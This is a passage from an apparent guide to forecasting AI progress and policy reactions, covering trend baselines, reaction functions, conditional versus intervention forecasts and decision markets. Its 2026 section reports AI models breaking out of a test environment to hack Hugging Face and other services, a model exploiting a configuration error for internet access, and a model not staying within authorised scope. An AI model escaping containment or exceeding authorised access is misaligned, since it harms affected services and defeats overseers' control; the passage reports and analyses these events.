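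Separate records also help when the baseline changes, because a small net change can combine large policy effects that partly offset each other. Between January 2025 and February 2026, CBO raised its projection of total deficits for 2026–2035 by $1.4 trillion, or 6%. One large tax and spending law added $4.7 trillion and administrative actions on immigration added $0.5 trillion, while higher tariffs subtracted $3.0 trillion.

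### Several policy assumptions side by side

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets and policy, publishes several scenarios instead of one baseline. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) divides them into exploratory and normative, much as Jantsch divided forecasts. Evans's article *IEA* (2026), on the climate news site Carbon Brief, lists the same three main scenarios for the 2026 edition. The figures below for that edition come from Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026).

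| Scenario | Policy assumption | Electricity's share of final energy use in 2035 | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Only measures implemented by August 2026 | 28% | About 2.9°C by 2100 |
| Stated Policies | Also firmly developed plans that are not yet in force | 29% | About 2.5°C by 2100 |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Whatever the goal requires | 35% | A peak of about 1.7°C, then below 1.5°C by 2100 |

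For some questions, the choice between the exploratory scenarios hardly matters. The electricity shares are almost equal, and Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reported that total electricity demand rose by around 40% by 2035 in both scenarios of the previous edition. Forecasters can spend less time on politics when estimating such quantities.

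"Current policy" still requires interpretation when a policy has an end date. Japan's efficiency standard sets a target for new cars of about 4 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres in 2030. In the Current Policies Scenario, new cars still use about 4 litres after that. In the Stated Policies Scenario, the government keeps tightening the standard, and new cars use about 3 litres in 2050. Either scenario could be described as "no change", because the first keeps the policy at the same level and the second roughly continues its direction.

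The scenarios also differ in their assumptions about technology. In *Context and scenario design*, the IEA states that it assumes new technologies face greater obstacles under Current Policies, and it acknowledges that the resulting adoption tends to be slower than in recent years. The 0.4°C difference between 2.9°C and 2.5°C therefore combines the effect of the additional policies with the effect of different technology assumptions. To isolate the effect of the policies, the IEA would have to change them while keeping the technology assumptions the same.

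Neither exploratory scenario shows announced plans carried out in full. The IEA used to publish an Announced Pledges Scenario in which every country met its targets on time, but it left this out in 2025 because many countries had not yet submitted new targets. In 2026, after the Iran war disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, it added an Additional Response Case, which models governments reacting more strongly to the energy crisis by speeding up electrification. By 2035, heat pump sales in energy-importing regions are about 50% higher than under Stated Policies, and electric car sales about 10% higher. This case is close to a separate reaction layer, but like a what-if study, it estimates the effect of a response and not its probability.

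The choice of baseline can itself become political. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA*, an article on the 2025 edition, the agency revived its Current Policies Scenario after pressure from the Trump administration. The IEA says it dropped the scenario during the turmoil of the pandemic and that it was worth another look now that the turmoil had passed. Both accounts could be true. Evans describes the scenario as one in which governments abandon their plans, while the IEA presents it as a snapshot of policies already in place. How likely the scenario seems to a reader will depend on which description they read.

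### When readers take a baseline for a prediction

The IEA says that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but some newspapers report them as forecasts. Daily Sabah's *No going back 'to way it was before' Iran war's energy shock* said the IEA "forecasts" that oil shipments through Hormuz could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026) gave the same figures but explained that they came from scenarios about replacing the shipments with new pipelines and other suppliers, and quoted the IEA's description of the result as an extreme case.

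Climate science had a much longer dispute of this kind over RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that researchers developed for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The pathway describes a world with no climate policy, rapid population growth and heavy use of coal. Many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", so readers thought its consequences were the ones to expect.

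Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating RCP8.5 as business as usual in a 2020 *Nature* commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would generally require coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century, and that the policies of the time implied about 3°C of warming, well below the level in RCP8.5. They still thought extreme scenarios were useful for studying severe risks, but argued that presenting one as likely makes cutting emissions look harder than it is and may encourage defeatism.

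Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched it to within 1%, and argued that it remained the best guide to mid-century. Their finding is relevant to a planner who cares about 2040, but it is weak support for using the pathway to predict 2100, since pathways that start close together can separate widely later. Hausfather and Peters have the better case about the label. "Business as usual" hid the assumption that there would be no climate policy, which had become less accurate as countries passed climate laws. An AI forecast of 128 hours "on present trends" could mislead in the same way if a reader doesn't know that it assumes no testing, no pause and no shortage of electricity.

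### Past reactions inside the trend

Extending METR's series doesn't produce a "no reaction" forecast, because people were reacting to AI throughout the period it covers. Investors put more money into AI when earlier models did well. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Companies changed their release plans because of existing or expected regulations. The measured doubling time is the net result, and the series alone doesn't show how much each reaction contributed.

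Extending the curve also assumes that these influences keep changing as before. If half of the growth in time horizons came from rising investment (another invented figure), holding investment at today's level would halve the growth rate. The doubling time would become eight months, and the horizon after a year would be 45 hours. The six-month pause gave the same figure, but here no government has acted and investors haven't withdrawn any money. As with Japan's cars, the forecaster has to decide whether "unchanged" means the same level or the same rate of change. A fitted exponential usually implies the same rate of change.

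Restrictions cause the opposite problem. If export controls have slowed progress, a fitted trend will be too slow for a world without them. It may also be wrong for a world that keeps them, because companies may find ways around the controls or use up their stocks of older chips. To remove the effect of the controls, the forecaster needs a separate estimate of how fast progress would have been without them, and should list that estimate on its own line instead of building it into the doubling time.

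### A trend entry written out

Here is how the illustrative forecast might look in a form that another person could check:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Series | 50% time horizon of publicly released AI systems, as measured by METR with Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Starting value | 16 hours, the upper limit of reliable measurement |
| Fitted period | 2024, with 2019 to early 2025 as a check |
| Functional form | Exponential, doubling every four months |
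| Result after a year | 128 hours, with a range of 52 to 256 for doubling times of seven to three months |
| Policy assumption | Policies as practised on 1 October 2026, with no pause and no compulsory testing |
| Other assumptions | Investment keeps growing at its recent rate, and export controls go on having the same effect |
| Reason to revise early | METR replaces its tasks, or AI systems largely automate more than half of AI research |

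Sarma and colleagues suggest the threshold in the last row as a sign that the assumptions behind slower forecasts need revision. The range covers only uncertainty about the doubling time, not the chance that governments will order a pause, which the forecaster has to estimate from evidence about governments.

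## Forecasting how governments and developers will react

The accident example gave a 60% chance that governments and developers would respond. Nobody can check that figure, because "respond" could mean anything from a company stopping one training run for a week to a parliament banning a whole class of AI systems. To build the reaction layer, the forecaster lists every actor whose decision could change the outcome, then writes down what actions each could take, what would trigger them, how long they would take and how strong their effects would be.

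### Actors, triggers and delays

A first, rough list for the United States might look like this:

| Actor | What it can do | Likely trigger | Time needed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Pause training or hold back a release | A security breach or a worrying test result | Days | Large while it lasts, but the company can end it at will |
| President | Issue an order or broker an agreement | Public alarm or pressure from industry | Weeks or months | Varies, and a successor can repeal it |
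| Regulator | Investigate companies under existing law | Evidence of harm to consumers | Months or years | Binding on the companies it pursues |
| Congress | Pass a law | A crisis and a deal between the parties | A year or more | Binding on everyone and hard to reverse |

Forecasters have to turn an entry such as "a year or more" into a probability for each date before they can use it. Because the trend continues during the delay, a law that suits the AI systems available when drafting starts may do little about those available when it takes effect. With the four-month doubling time used earlier, Congress might start drafting a law when the best systems have a 16-hour horizon, and the law might take effect a year later, when the best systems have a 128-hour horizon.

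Actors also react to one another. If one developer pauses, its rivals may pause too or use the time to catch up. The "strength" column should therefore record the effect on the outcome after everyone has adjusted, which can be much smaller than the effect on the developer that paused.

### Reaction functions

A *reaction function* is a rule that gives the response, or its probability, for each situation or each published forecast. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that there is a 50% chance of a frightening but minor AI incident by 2028. If it happens, the chance of an adequate response is 90%. If it doesn't, the chance is only 30%. The average is the familiar figure:

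0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

The forecaster now knows how to revise the forecast in 2028. After an alarming incident, the risk of a serious accident is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%. Without one, it is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5% = 22.5%. An incident halves the total risk of 15% because it makes governments more likely to act. This assumes that the incident reveals nothing new about the technology. It would probably also raise the 30%, and the forecaster would then have to change both entries.

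Reactions to forecasts need a separate function. In the earlier example, publication alone raised the chance of a response from 60% to 80%. An incident has victims and news coverage, whereas a minister can ignore a forecast or find an expert who disputes it, so evidence about reactions to incidents is poor evidence about reactions to forecasts. The two can also interact, since an accident may lead officials to read a forecast they had overlooked. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using forecasts as regulatory triggers, which would in effect write a reaction function into law.

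Estimating a reaction function from past behaviour is risky when the forecast concerns a new policy. A relationship estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This is now called the *Lucas critique*, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made the point in a 1976 paper about using statistical models to compare economic policies. In past data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might conclude that it could reduce unemployment by keeping inflation high. But the pattern depended partly on people not expecting the inflation. Once workers and firms expect it, they build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment disappears.

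Suppose AI companies usually disclose security incidents and pause for a week or two afterwards, and a legislator proposes a compulsory six-month pause after every disclosed incident. A forecaster can't estimate the total length of the pauses by multiplying the usual number of incidents by six months, because companies facing that penalty would take more care and might also call fewer events "incidents". Past evidence is still useful for forecasting the effects of small rule changes, which may not affect behaviour much. For a large change, the forecaster has to ask what each actor wants and how the new rule changes the easiest way to get it.

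### Promises, precedents and simulations

Some developers have published if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a certain step if a model reaches a certain capability. These commitments are close to ready-made reaction functions, but developers can revise them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

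A forecaster should therefore split a promise into steps. Say there is a 90% chance that the company recognises that a model has crossed the threshold, a 70% chance that the promise is still in force by then, and an 80% chance that the company keeps it. The chance of a pause under the promise is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50% (these figures are also invented). The forecaster then adds the chance that the company pauses for some other reason.

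Legislative base rates can help forecasters avoid overestimating a bill's chances. Only a few per cent of bills introduced in the US Congress become law. But many sponsors don't expect their bills to pass, so a bill with support from both parties has much better odds than average. Base rates also don't account for the influence of unusual leaders, which de Jouvenel considered a special difficulty of political forecasting.

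In a simulation exercise, officials or experts play governments and companies in an invented crisis. The players may think of moves that the forecaster missed, such as a rival hiring the staff of a company that has paused development. Simulations are less useful for estimating probabilities, because the players don't risk their own money or political office, and organisers can rarely repeat a game often enough to measure how frequently each outcome occurs.

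### Asking experts for the odds

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and the experts identified developments that might lead to each. Small teams then forecast how likely a policy was with and without some earlier event, and how likely a later outcome was with and without the policy. On average, five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus reported the medians.

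The most relevant result for a reaction layer was about US limits on the computing power that developers may use in training. Participants gave such limits a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They repeatedly explained that a warning shot could win support for policies that had seemed politically impossible.

The organisers defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that leads a head of state, cabinet member or similar official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. The definition therefore includes part of the government reaction, and it selects cases in which officials are already paying attention. As a result, the gap between 30% and 10% probably overstates the effect of the damage alone.

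We can also check whether these forecasts are consistent. Participants gave a 15% chance of limits on computing power by 2027. The chance by 2025 can't have been higher, so the chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2025 can't have exceeded 25%, because 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. Yet participants gave an 80% chance of one by 2030. Either they expected most of the danger to come after 2025, or different people answered the different questions. The second explanation is quite likely, since each question got only five or six answers.

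Other forecasts were similarly pessimistic about policy. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026, and a 16% chance that it would sign a treaty with China on the transparency of such runs by 2030. They also thought that reactions might have side effects. They gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030, but 68% if computing power were limited, since the leading companies could then no longer pull far ahead.

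A reporting requirement was considered unlikely at the workshop, but about half a year later, in October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. His successor repealed the order in January 2025, before the forecast's closing date. A question about a policy reaction should therefore state whether the policy only has to be adopted by the closing date or must still be in force then.

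*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a 2025 workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours online forecasting whether the US government would take charge of AI development. They first made private estimates, then saw one another's figures and data on historical precedents, discussed them and revised their estimates.

The question concerned the first system able to make leading teams' AI research ten times faster. Assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035, the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would do so. The government would have to decide when training starts and stops, and also acquire the finished model. Strict oversight of a private company would not count. The 34% breaks down as follows:

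| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company legally compelled to build the system | 3% |

The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, and discussion barely changed anyone's estimate.

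Historical precedents also left the forecast uncertain. The organisers classified 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the earlier AI developments. With equal weight on all five categories, their statistical tool gave an estimate of 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. The historical base rate for a government takeover therefore depends heavily on which category a forecaster uses.

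The participants' reasons are more helpful than their average of 34%. Four of the 11 argued that the system might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it. The chance of this reaction therefore depends on when the system arrives, which a single probability doesn't show. It would be better to ask separately how likely the reaction is if the system arrives in 2028 and if it arrives in 2034.

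### What prompted the reactions of 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test of developers' promises than a workshop. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote afterwards that the attack had reinforced the need to keep safeguards ahead of the risks, including by "pacing capabilities when needed". In an August post, it said that immediately after the incident it had paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code.

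In August OpenAI also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. The incident had already happened, but the second reason is close to a forecast, because OpenAI acted on what the model might be able to do before establishing that it had crossed the threshold. The written commitment mattered, but the company moved earlier than a literal reading of the commitment's "if" condition would suggest.

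OpenAI paused training a second time in September, clearly in response to an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly in response to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

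These reactions were fast, but their effects were small compared with the uncertainty in the trend. In the illustrative forecast of 128 hours after a year, an 11-day halt to all progress would lower the forecast to about 120 hours, and adding the two-week pause would lower it to about 111. With no pause, a doubling time of seven months instead of four would lower it to 52. A forecaster who correctly predicted that OpenAI would pause after an incident could still have badly overestimated the effect by assuming a six-month pause.

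Governments' reactions have more complicated causes. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 through a legislative bargain. An incident is unlikely to explain the delay, since it would normally be a reason to bring safety duties forward. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most capable models, also emerged from political negotiation and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It partly anticipates disasters that haven't happened, but that doesn't show that any particular forecast prompted it. Europe delayed duties while New York added them, so a single entry for "more regulation" wouldn't describe both reactions.

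In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. The order, which came before the July attack, was seemingly a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the one-page document creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding".

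Both an incident and a bargain seem to have shaped the accord. One of its stated aims is to stop models from hacking technical systems in unintended ways, as happened in July. But the administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, and the companies accepted a text that nobody can enforce. The July hacking helps explain why the government acted and what the accord covers, and the bargain explains why the accord is weak. A forecaster should estimate the effects of incidents and bargaining separately, because another incident might produce another agreement that is no stronger.

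The companies set dates for the accord's commitments at a later meeting. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They said only that they "will aim" to hold a first board committee review by the January date. These commitments make convenient forecasting questions because each has a deadline and an observable result.

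The accord also shows how much the wording of a question can matter. AI Pathways gave a 50% chance that three of the largest developers would jointly commit to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities before 2027. Six companies have signed the accord, but it doesn't require any of them to build or release less. Read strictly, the forecast has not come true so far, though someone who counts a voluntary promise of outside audits as a commitment to constrain development could disagree.

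Checking the order of events can show that an explanation is wrong. Baker Botts says that pressure from federal agencies intensified after the summer's breaches, and cites an investigation of AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But Axios reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The disclosure therefore can't have prompted the investigation, though the incident may have intensified it.

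### Do societies sleepwalk?

Stefan Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" to mean underestimating how far societies adapt. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it, and because people often shift between predicting a disaster and warning of one. The bias is only one reason to lower an estimate of risk, and Schubert doesn't claim that societies always respond in time.

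Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, applies the idea to stories about AI, many of which assume what he calls an inattentive humanity. In one by Marius Hobbhahn, the public forgets incidents such as an AI model hacking a large computing cluster as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert replied that people would react more strongly, because oil spills are familiar, whereas AI is poorly understood and becomes more powerful every year. Barnett thought the political activity of 2023, including Biden's order, had strengthened Schubert's point. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models.

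Officials and companies were still responding to the real hacking incident of 2026 three months later, which supports Schubert's view about attention. The incident supports Barnett's larger expectation less well, because Biden's order was no longer in force and the accord that followed was voluntary, though Barnett's forecast covers years still to come. He worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules.

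Anton Leicht's *Powerless Predictions* emphasises the opposite failure, in which advocates have good forecasts of the technology but not of how politicians will react. Leicht argues that sophisticated AI forecasts have had very little influence on policy strategy, even among the advocates closest to the forecasters. In his view, the safety campaigns of 2023 and 2024 failed to anticipate that growing commercial use would change politicians' incentives, or that allying closely with one party would put their gains at risk from the other. He cites the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI and the veto of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

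Leicht and Schubert disagree less than they seem to. Schubert writes about how people respond to danger, and Leicht mainly about whether predictions shape the plans of people who want to influence policy. Leicht thinks governments act during brief windows after events such as the first major misuse of AI or the first visible job losses. Societies could therefore respond strongly to incidents but hardly at all to forecasts. Events in 2026 fit this fairly well. The closest case to a forecast that demonstrably changed behaviour was OpenAI's assessment of its own next model, which OpenAI could itself act on.

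Leicht and Barnett have a more serious disagreement. Barnett expects rules to become stricter as AI becomes more capable and people grow more afraid. Leicht expects more capable AI to be worth more money and bring more geopolitical advantage, which strengthens resistance to rules. If both fear and resistance grow, the reaction function may rise at first and then fall, and a straight line fitted to the early years would not predict the fall. Leicht's idea of windows can help predict which will prevail after a particular incident, based on whether someone has already drafted a policy that fits the incident and has the political allies to pass it.

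Forecasters can detect sleepwalk bias by recording the probabilities they give to responses and checking how many happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 different responses a 10% chance each, and eight of them happen. If the responses were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would see eight or more only about once in 2,400 such sets. Real responses often share a cause, such as one incident that sets off several, so the evidence would be weaker, though still worrying. The forecaster has to choose the cases beforehand, because a list compiled from memory will over-represent famous disasters that people averted. It may also include cases such as the year 2000 problem, where it is hard to tell how bad things would have been without the effort to prevent it.

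The opposite error is to expect too much from a response. Someone who correctly predicted an AI agreement in 2026 but wrongly assumed that it would be enforceable made this error. Counting new policies won't reveal it, so forecasters should also predict when each policy will take effect, which companies it will bind and whether it will still be in force two years later.

Comparing officials' plans just before and just after a forecast is published, in a period without incidents, can show whether a forecaster overestimates the influence of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expected publication to raise the chance of a law from 60% to 80%, but no draft, budget or timetable changed until an accident months later. Then the accident caused the 20-point increase that the forecaster attributed to publication. If officials instead changed their plans before anything went wrong, and named the forecast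 as their reason, Leicht would be too pessimistic about the influence of forecasts.

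## Asking what a policy would change

A forecaster who knows how likely parliament is to regulate AI still doesn't know what the regulation would achieve. To find its effect, a planner needs an *intervention forecast*, the probability of an outcome if somebody imposed the policy whatever the circumstances. The conditional questions that Sarma and colleagues recommend produce a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome in the cases where a named event or policy occurs. A forecaster might estimate the risk of an accident if parliament regulates and the risk if it doesn't, and the teams at the AI Pathways workshop answered pairs of questions like these. The difference between the two answers is generally not the effect of the policy, because parliaments don't decide at random when to regulate.

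### How a helpful law can look harmful

Another invented example shows how much the two can differ. AI progress has a 30% chance of being dangerous and is otherwise mild. Parliament regulates in 60% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the mild ones. Regulation halves the risk of an accident in both, from 40% to 20% if progress is dangerous and from 4% to 2% if it is mild. The table divides 10,000 possible futures into the four combinations of dangerous or mild progress, with or without regulation.

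| AI progress | Regulation | Futures | Accident risk | Futures with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | 1,800 | 20% | 360 |
| Dangerous | No | 1,200 | 40% | 480 |
| Mild | Yes | 700 | 2% | 14 |
| Mild | No | 6,300 | 4% | 252 |

Parliament regulates in 2,500 futures, and 374 of those contain an accident, so the conditional forecast with regulation is 15.0%. Of the other 7,500 futures, 732 contain an accident, so the conditional forecast without regulation is 9.8%. Regulation halves the risk wherever parliament adopts it, but it appears to raise the risk by about five percentage points because 72% of the regulated futures are dangerous, compared with 16% of the unregulated ones.

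For the intervention forecasts, the forecaster imposes regulation in all 10,000 futures, and then in none of them:

With regulation: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

Without regulation: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 4% = 14.8%

Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(accident | regulation) and the intervention forecast as P(accident | do(regulation)). Both are weighted averages of the same two risks, 20% under dangerous progress and 2% under mild progress. The conditional forecast uses the shares of dangerous and mild progress among regulated futures (72% and 28%), while the intervention forecast uses their shares among all futures (30% and 70%).

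All four figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. An insurer that hears parliament has regulated should raise its prices from a level that reflects the unconditional risk of 11.1% towards one that reflects 15.0%, because the regulation is evidence of dangerous progress. A minister deciding whether to propose the law needs the other pair. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the law reduces expected damage by $7.4 billion, but a minister who used the conditional forecasts would think it increased expected damage by more than $5 billion.

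The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

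### From conditional forecasts to the effect of a policy

The best place to start is the shared cause, which in this example is the danger of AI progress. It affects the chances of both regulation and an accident. The forecaster asks what the risk is in each row of the table, asks separately how likely dangerous progress is, and then weights the risks by that likelihood. This works perfectly in the example because "dangerous" has a precise meaning. In practice, the forecaster has to substitute something observable, such as the result of a safety test.

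An imperfect substitute removes only part of the bias. Suppose AI systems fail the test in 80% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the mild ones, and parliament responds to the danger itself rather than to the test. The forecaster asks for the risk with and without regulation for each test result, then weights the answers by how likely each result is. The risk comes out at 11.8% with regulation and 11.7% without, so the law no longer looks harmful but appears to have no benefit. The test is fairly good, but some bias remains because parliament knows more about the danger than the test reveals.

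The forecaster also has to avoid conditioning on anything the policy changes. A question about accident risk "if parliament regulates and there are few near misses afterwards" would hide part of the benefit, since regulation may work by preventing near misses.

The question should also specify why and when parliament acts. "If parliament regulates by 2030" covers both a law passed in panic after an incident and one that a small party demanded in coalition talks. Only the first suggests that AI has become more dangerous. A better condition might be that parliament passes a named bill in March 2027 as part of a budget deal, with no major incident beforehand.

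Asking about an early decision and a later outcome does not always isolate the decision's effect, as Dynomight shows with Tesla's share price. A falling price could lead the board to fire Elon Musk, so the price might be lower in the cases where he is fired. Asking about a dismissal next week and the share price in six months largely removes that possibility. But if there were a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him, his dismissal would make the rumour more credible, and traders would then expect her to damage the company in other ways too. The price conditional on his dismissal could be lower even if his successor would run Tesla slightly better. A question that gave an innocent reason for the dismissal would avoid this.

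A forecaster can also estimate a policy's effect by asking about each step through which it would work. Suppose the law requires safety tests before release. The forecaster can ask what share of dangerous systems the law would cover (say 80%), how often a test would find the fault (90%), and how often the company would then repair it properly (70%). Multiplying these gives the share of dangerous systems that would be repaired, about 50%, which is one way to arrive at the halving in the example. People can check some of these estimates long before parliament votes, for instance by planting faults in AI systems and seeing how many the testers find. The calculation omits side effects, such as companies moving abroad, so the forecaster has to ask about those separately.

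This also makes disagreements easier to locate. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's decomposition of a question and putting in one's own probabilities to see what forecast results. Two officials who disagree about the effect of a law might find they differ only about how often companies repair the faults.

Policymakers should randomise where possible. If a coin toss decided whether parliament regulated, dangerous progress would be equally common with and without regulation, so the conditional and intervention forecasts would be the same. Parliaments won't decide national AI laws at random, but a regulator with too few inspectors to visit every company at once could choose the order of inspections at random, then compare the companies it has inspected with those still waiting.

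### Decision markets

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to choose between options. In such a *decision market*, people trade contracts on what will happen under each option, and a decision-maker uses the prices to choose one. The market cancels bets on the options not chosen and returns the money. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes how an aid organisation might use a decision market to estimate how much a water purification project would reduce mortality, and compare the project with others competing for the same money. Hanson calls the use of such markets in government "futarchy".

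Because of the refund, the price is a conditional forecast. In the regulation example, a contract that pays $1 if there is an accident would trade at about 15 cents when it is conditional on parliament regulating, and at about 10 cents when it is conditional on parliament not regulating. A government that followed those prices would reject a law that halves the risk.

Decision markets can also reward dishonesty, a problem that Chen, Kash and colleagues analysed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked against what happens, because the other options are never tried. An expert may therefore profit from misstating a forecast to steer the choice.

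Suppose a ministry will fund whichever of two training programmes has the higher forecast chance of meeting its target. An expert believes that programme A has a 50% chance and programme B only 5%. The ministry pays her $100 minus $100 times the squared error of her forecast for the programme it funds. If she is honest, the ministry funds A and she can expect $75, because A's outcome is so uncertain. If she claims that A has only a 4% chance, the ministry funds B, and no one discovers the lie because A never runs. She can then expect about $95 for her honest forecast that B will probably fail.

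Chen and colleagues found that incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of being chosen. The ministry can usually pick the better programme but sometimes pick the other, and divide each payment by the probability of picking the programme it picked. If a programme has a 10% chance of being picked, the payment for a forecast about it is multiplied by ten when it is picked. The average payment for each forecast is then the same whatever the probabilities, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. She can expect about $170 in total if she is honest about both programmes, and about $149 if she lies about A.

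To keep forecasters honest in this way, the ministry must occasionally fund a programme it expects to fail, and it may owe $1,000 for one forecast. If the less promising option has only a 1% chance of being chosen, the possible payment rises to $10,000. That may be tolerable for a training programme, but a government would find it much harder to explain rejecting a safety law by lottery.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative, in which a single expert recommends an action and has incentives that match the decision-maker's own. That may produce a good choice, but it gives the ministry no probabilities to record, so nobody can later tell whether the expert was wrong about the technology or about the law.

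### Dynomight and Hanson on confounding

Hanson knew about the gap between conditional forecasts and effects from the start. His slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* described a society that makes a wrong decision because of this bias. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) made a similar case by comparing conditional markets with observational studies in medicine. The argument became sharper in 2025, when Dynomight called the flaw fundamental and Hanson called it minor.

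Dynomight uses a bet on two coins to argue that the problem remains even if everyone commits to following the market, which many people hope would solve it by taking the choice away from officials with private knowledge. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that this result is heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, pay $1 for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice on present knowledge, but a sensible trader pays more for a contract on B. If other traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If they find out that it always lands heads, they will bid it up and the contract will pay $1. The probability of heads *given that the market chooses B* may therefore be close to 100%,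 while the probability if someone simply flips B is 59%.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. Until he revealed it, the traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

Dynomight also gives a proof that no payment formula can fix the problem in a market that cancels all bets below some price. The payments never depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will bid the same amount, even though they disagree about the effect of the choice. The proof does not apply to the payment scheme that goes with Chen and colleagues' result, because that scheme never rules out an option completely.

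In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin examples produce badly biased prices and that acting on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after the market sets a price but before somebody decides. To avoid this, he proposes that insiders be free to trade, so that prices reflect what the decision-makers know, and that organisers announce the moment of decision just before it comes. If nobody knows when that will be, each round of the market can include "wait and decide later" as an option. In Bailey's experiment, the prices did point to the right coin by the time the market closed.

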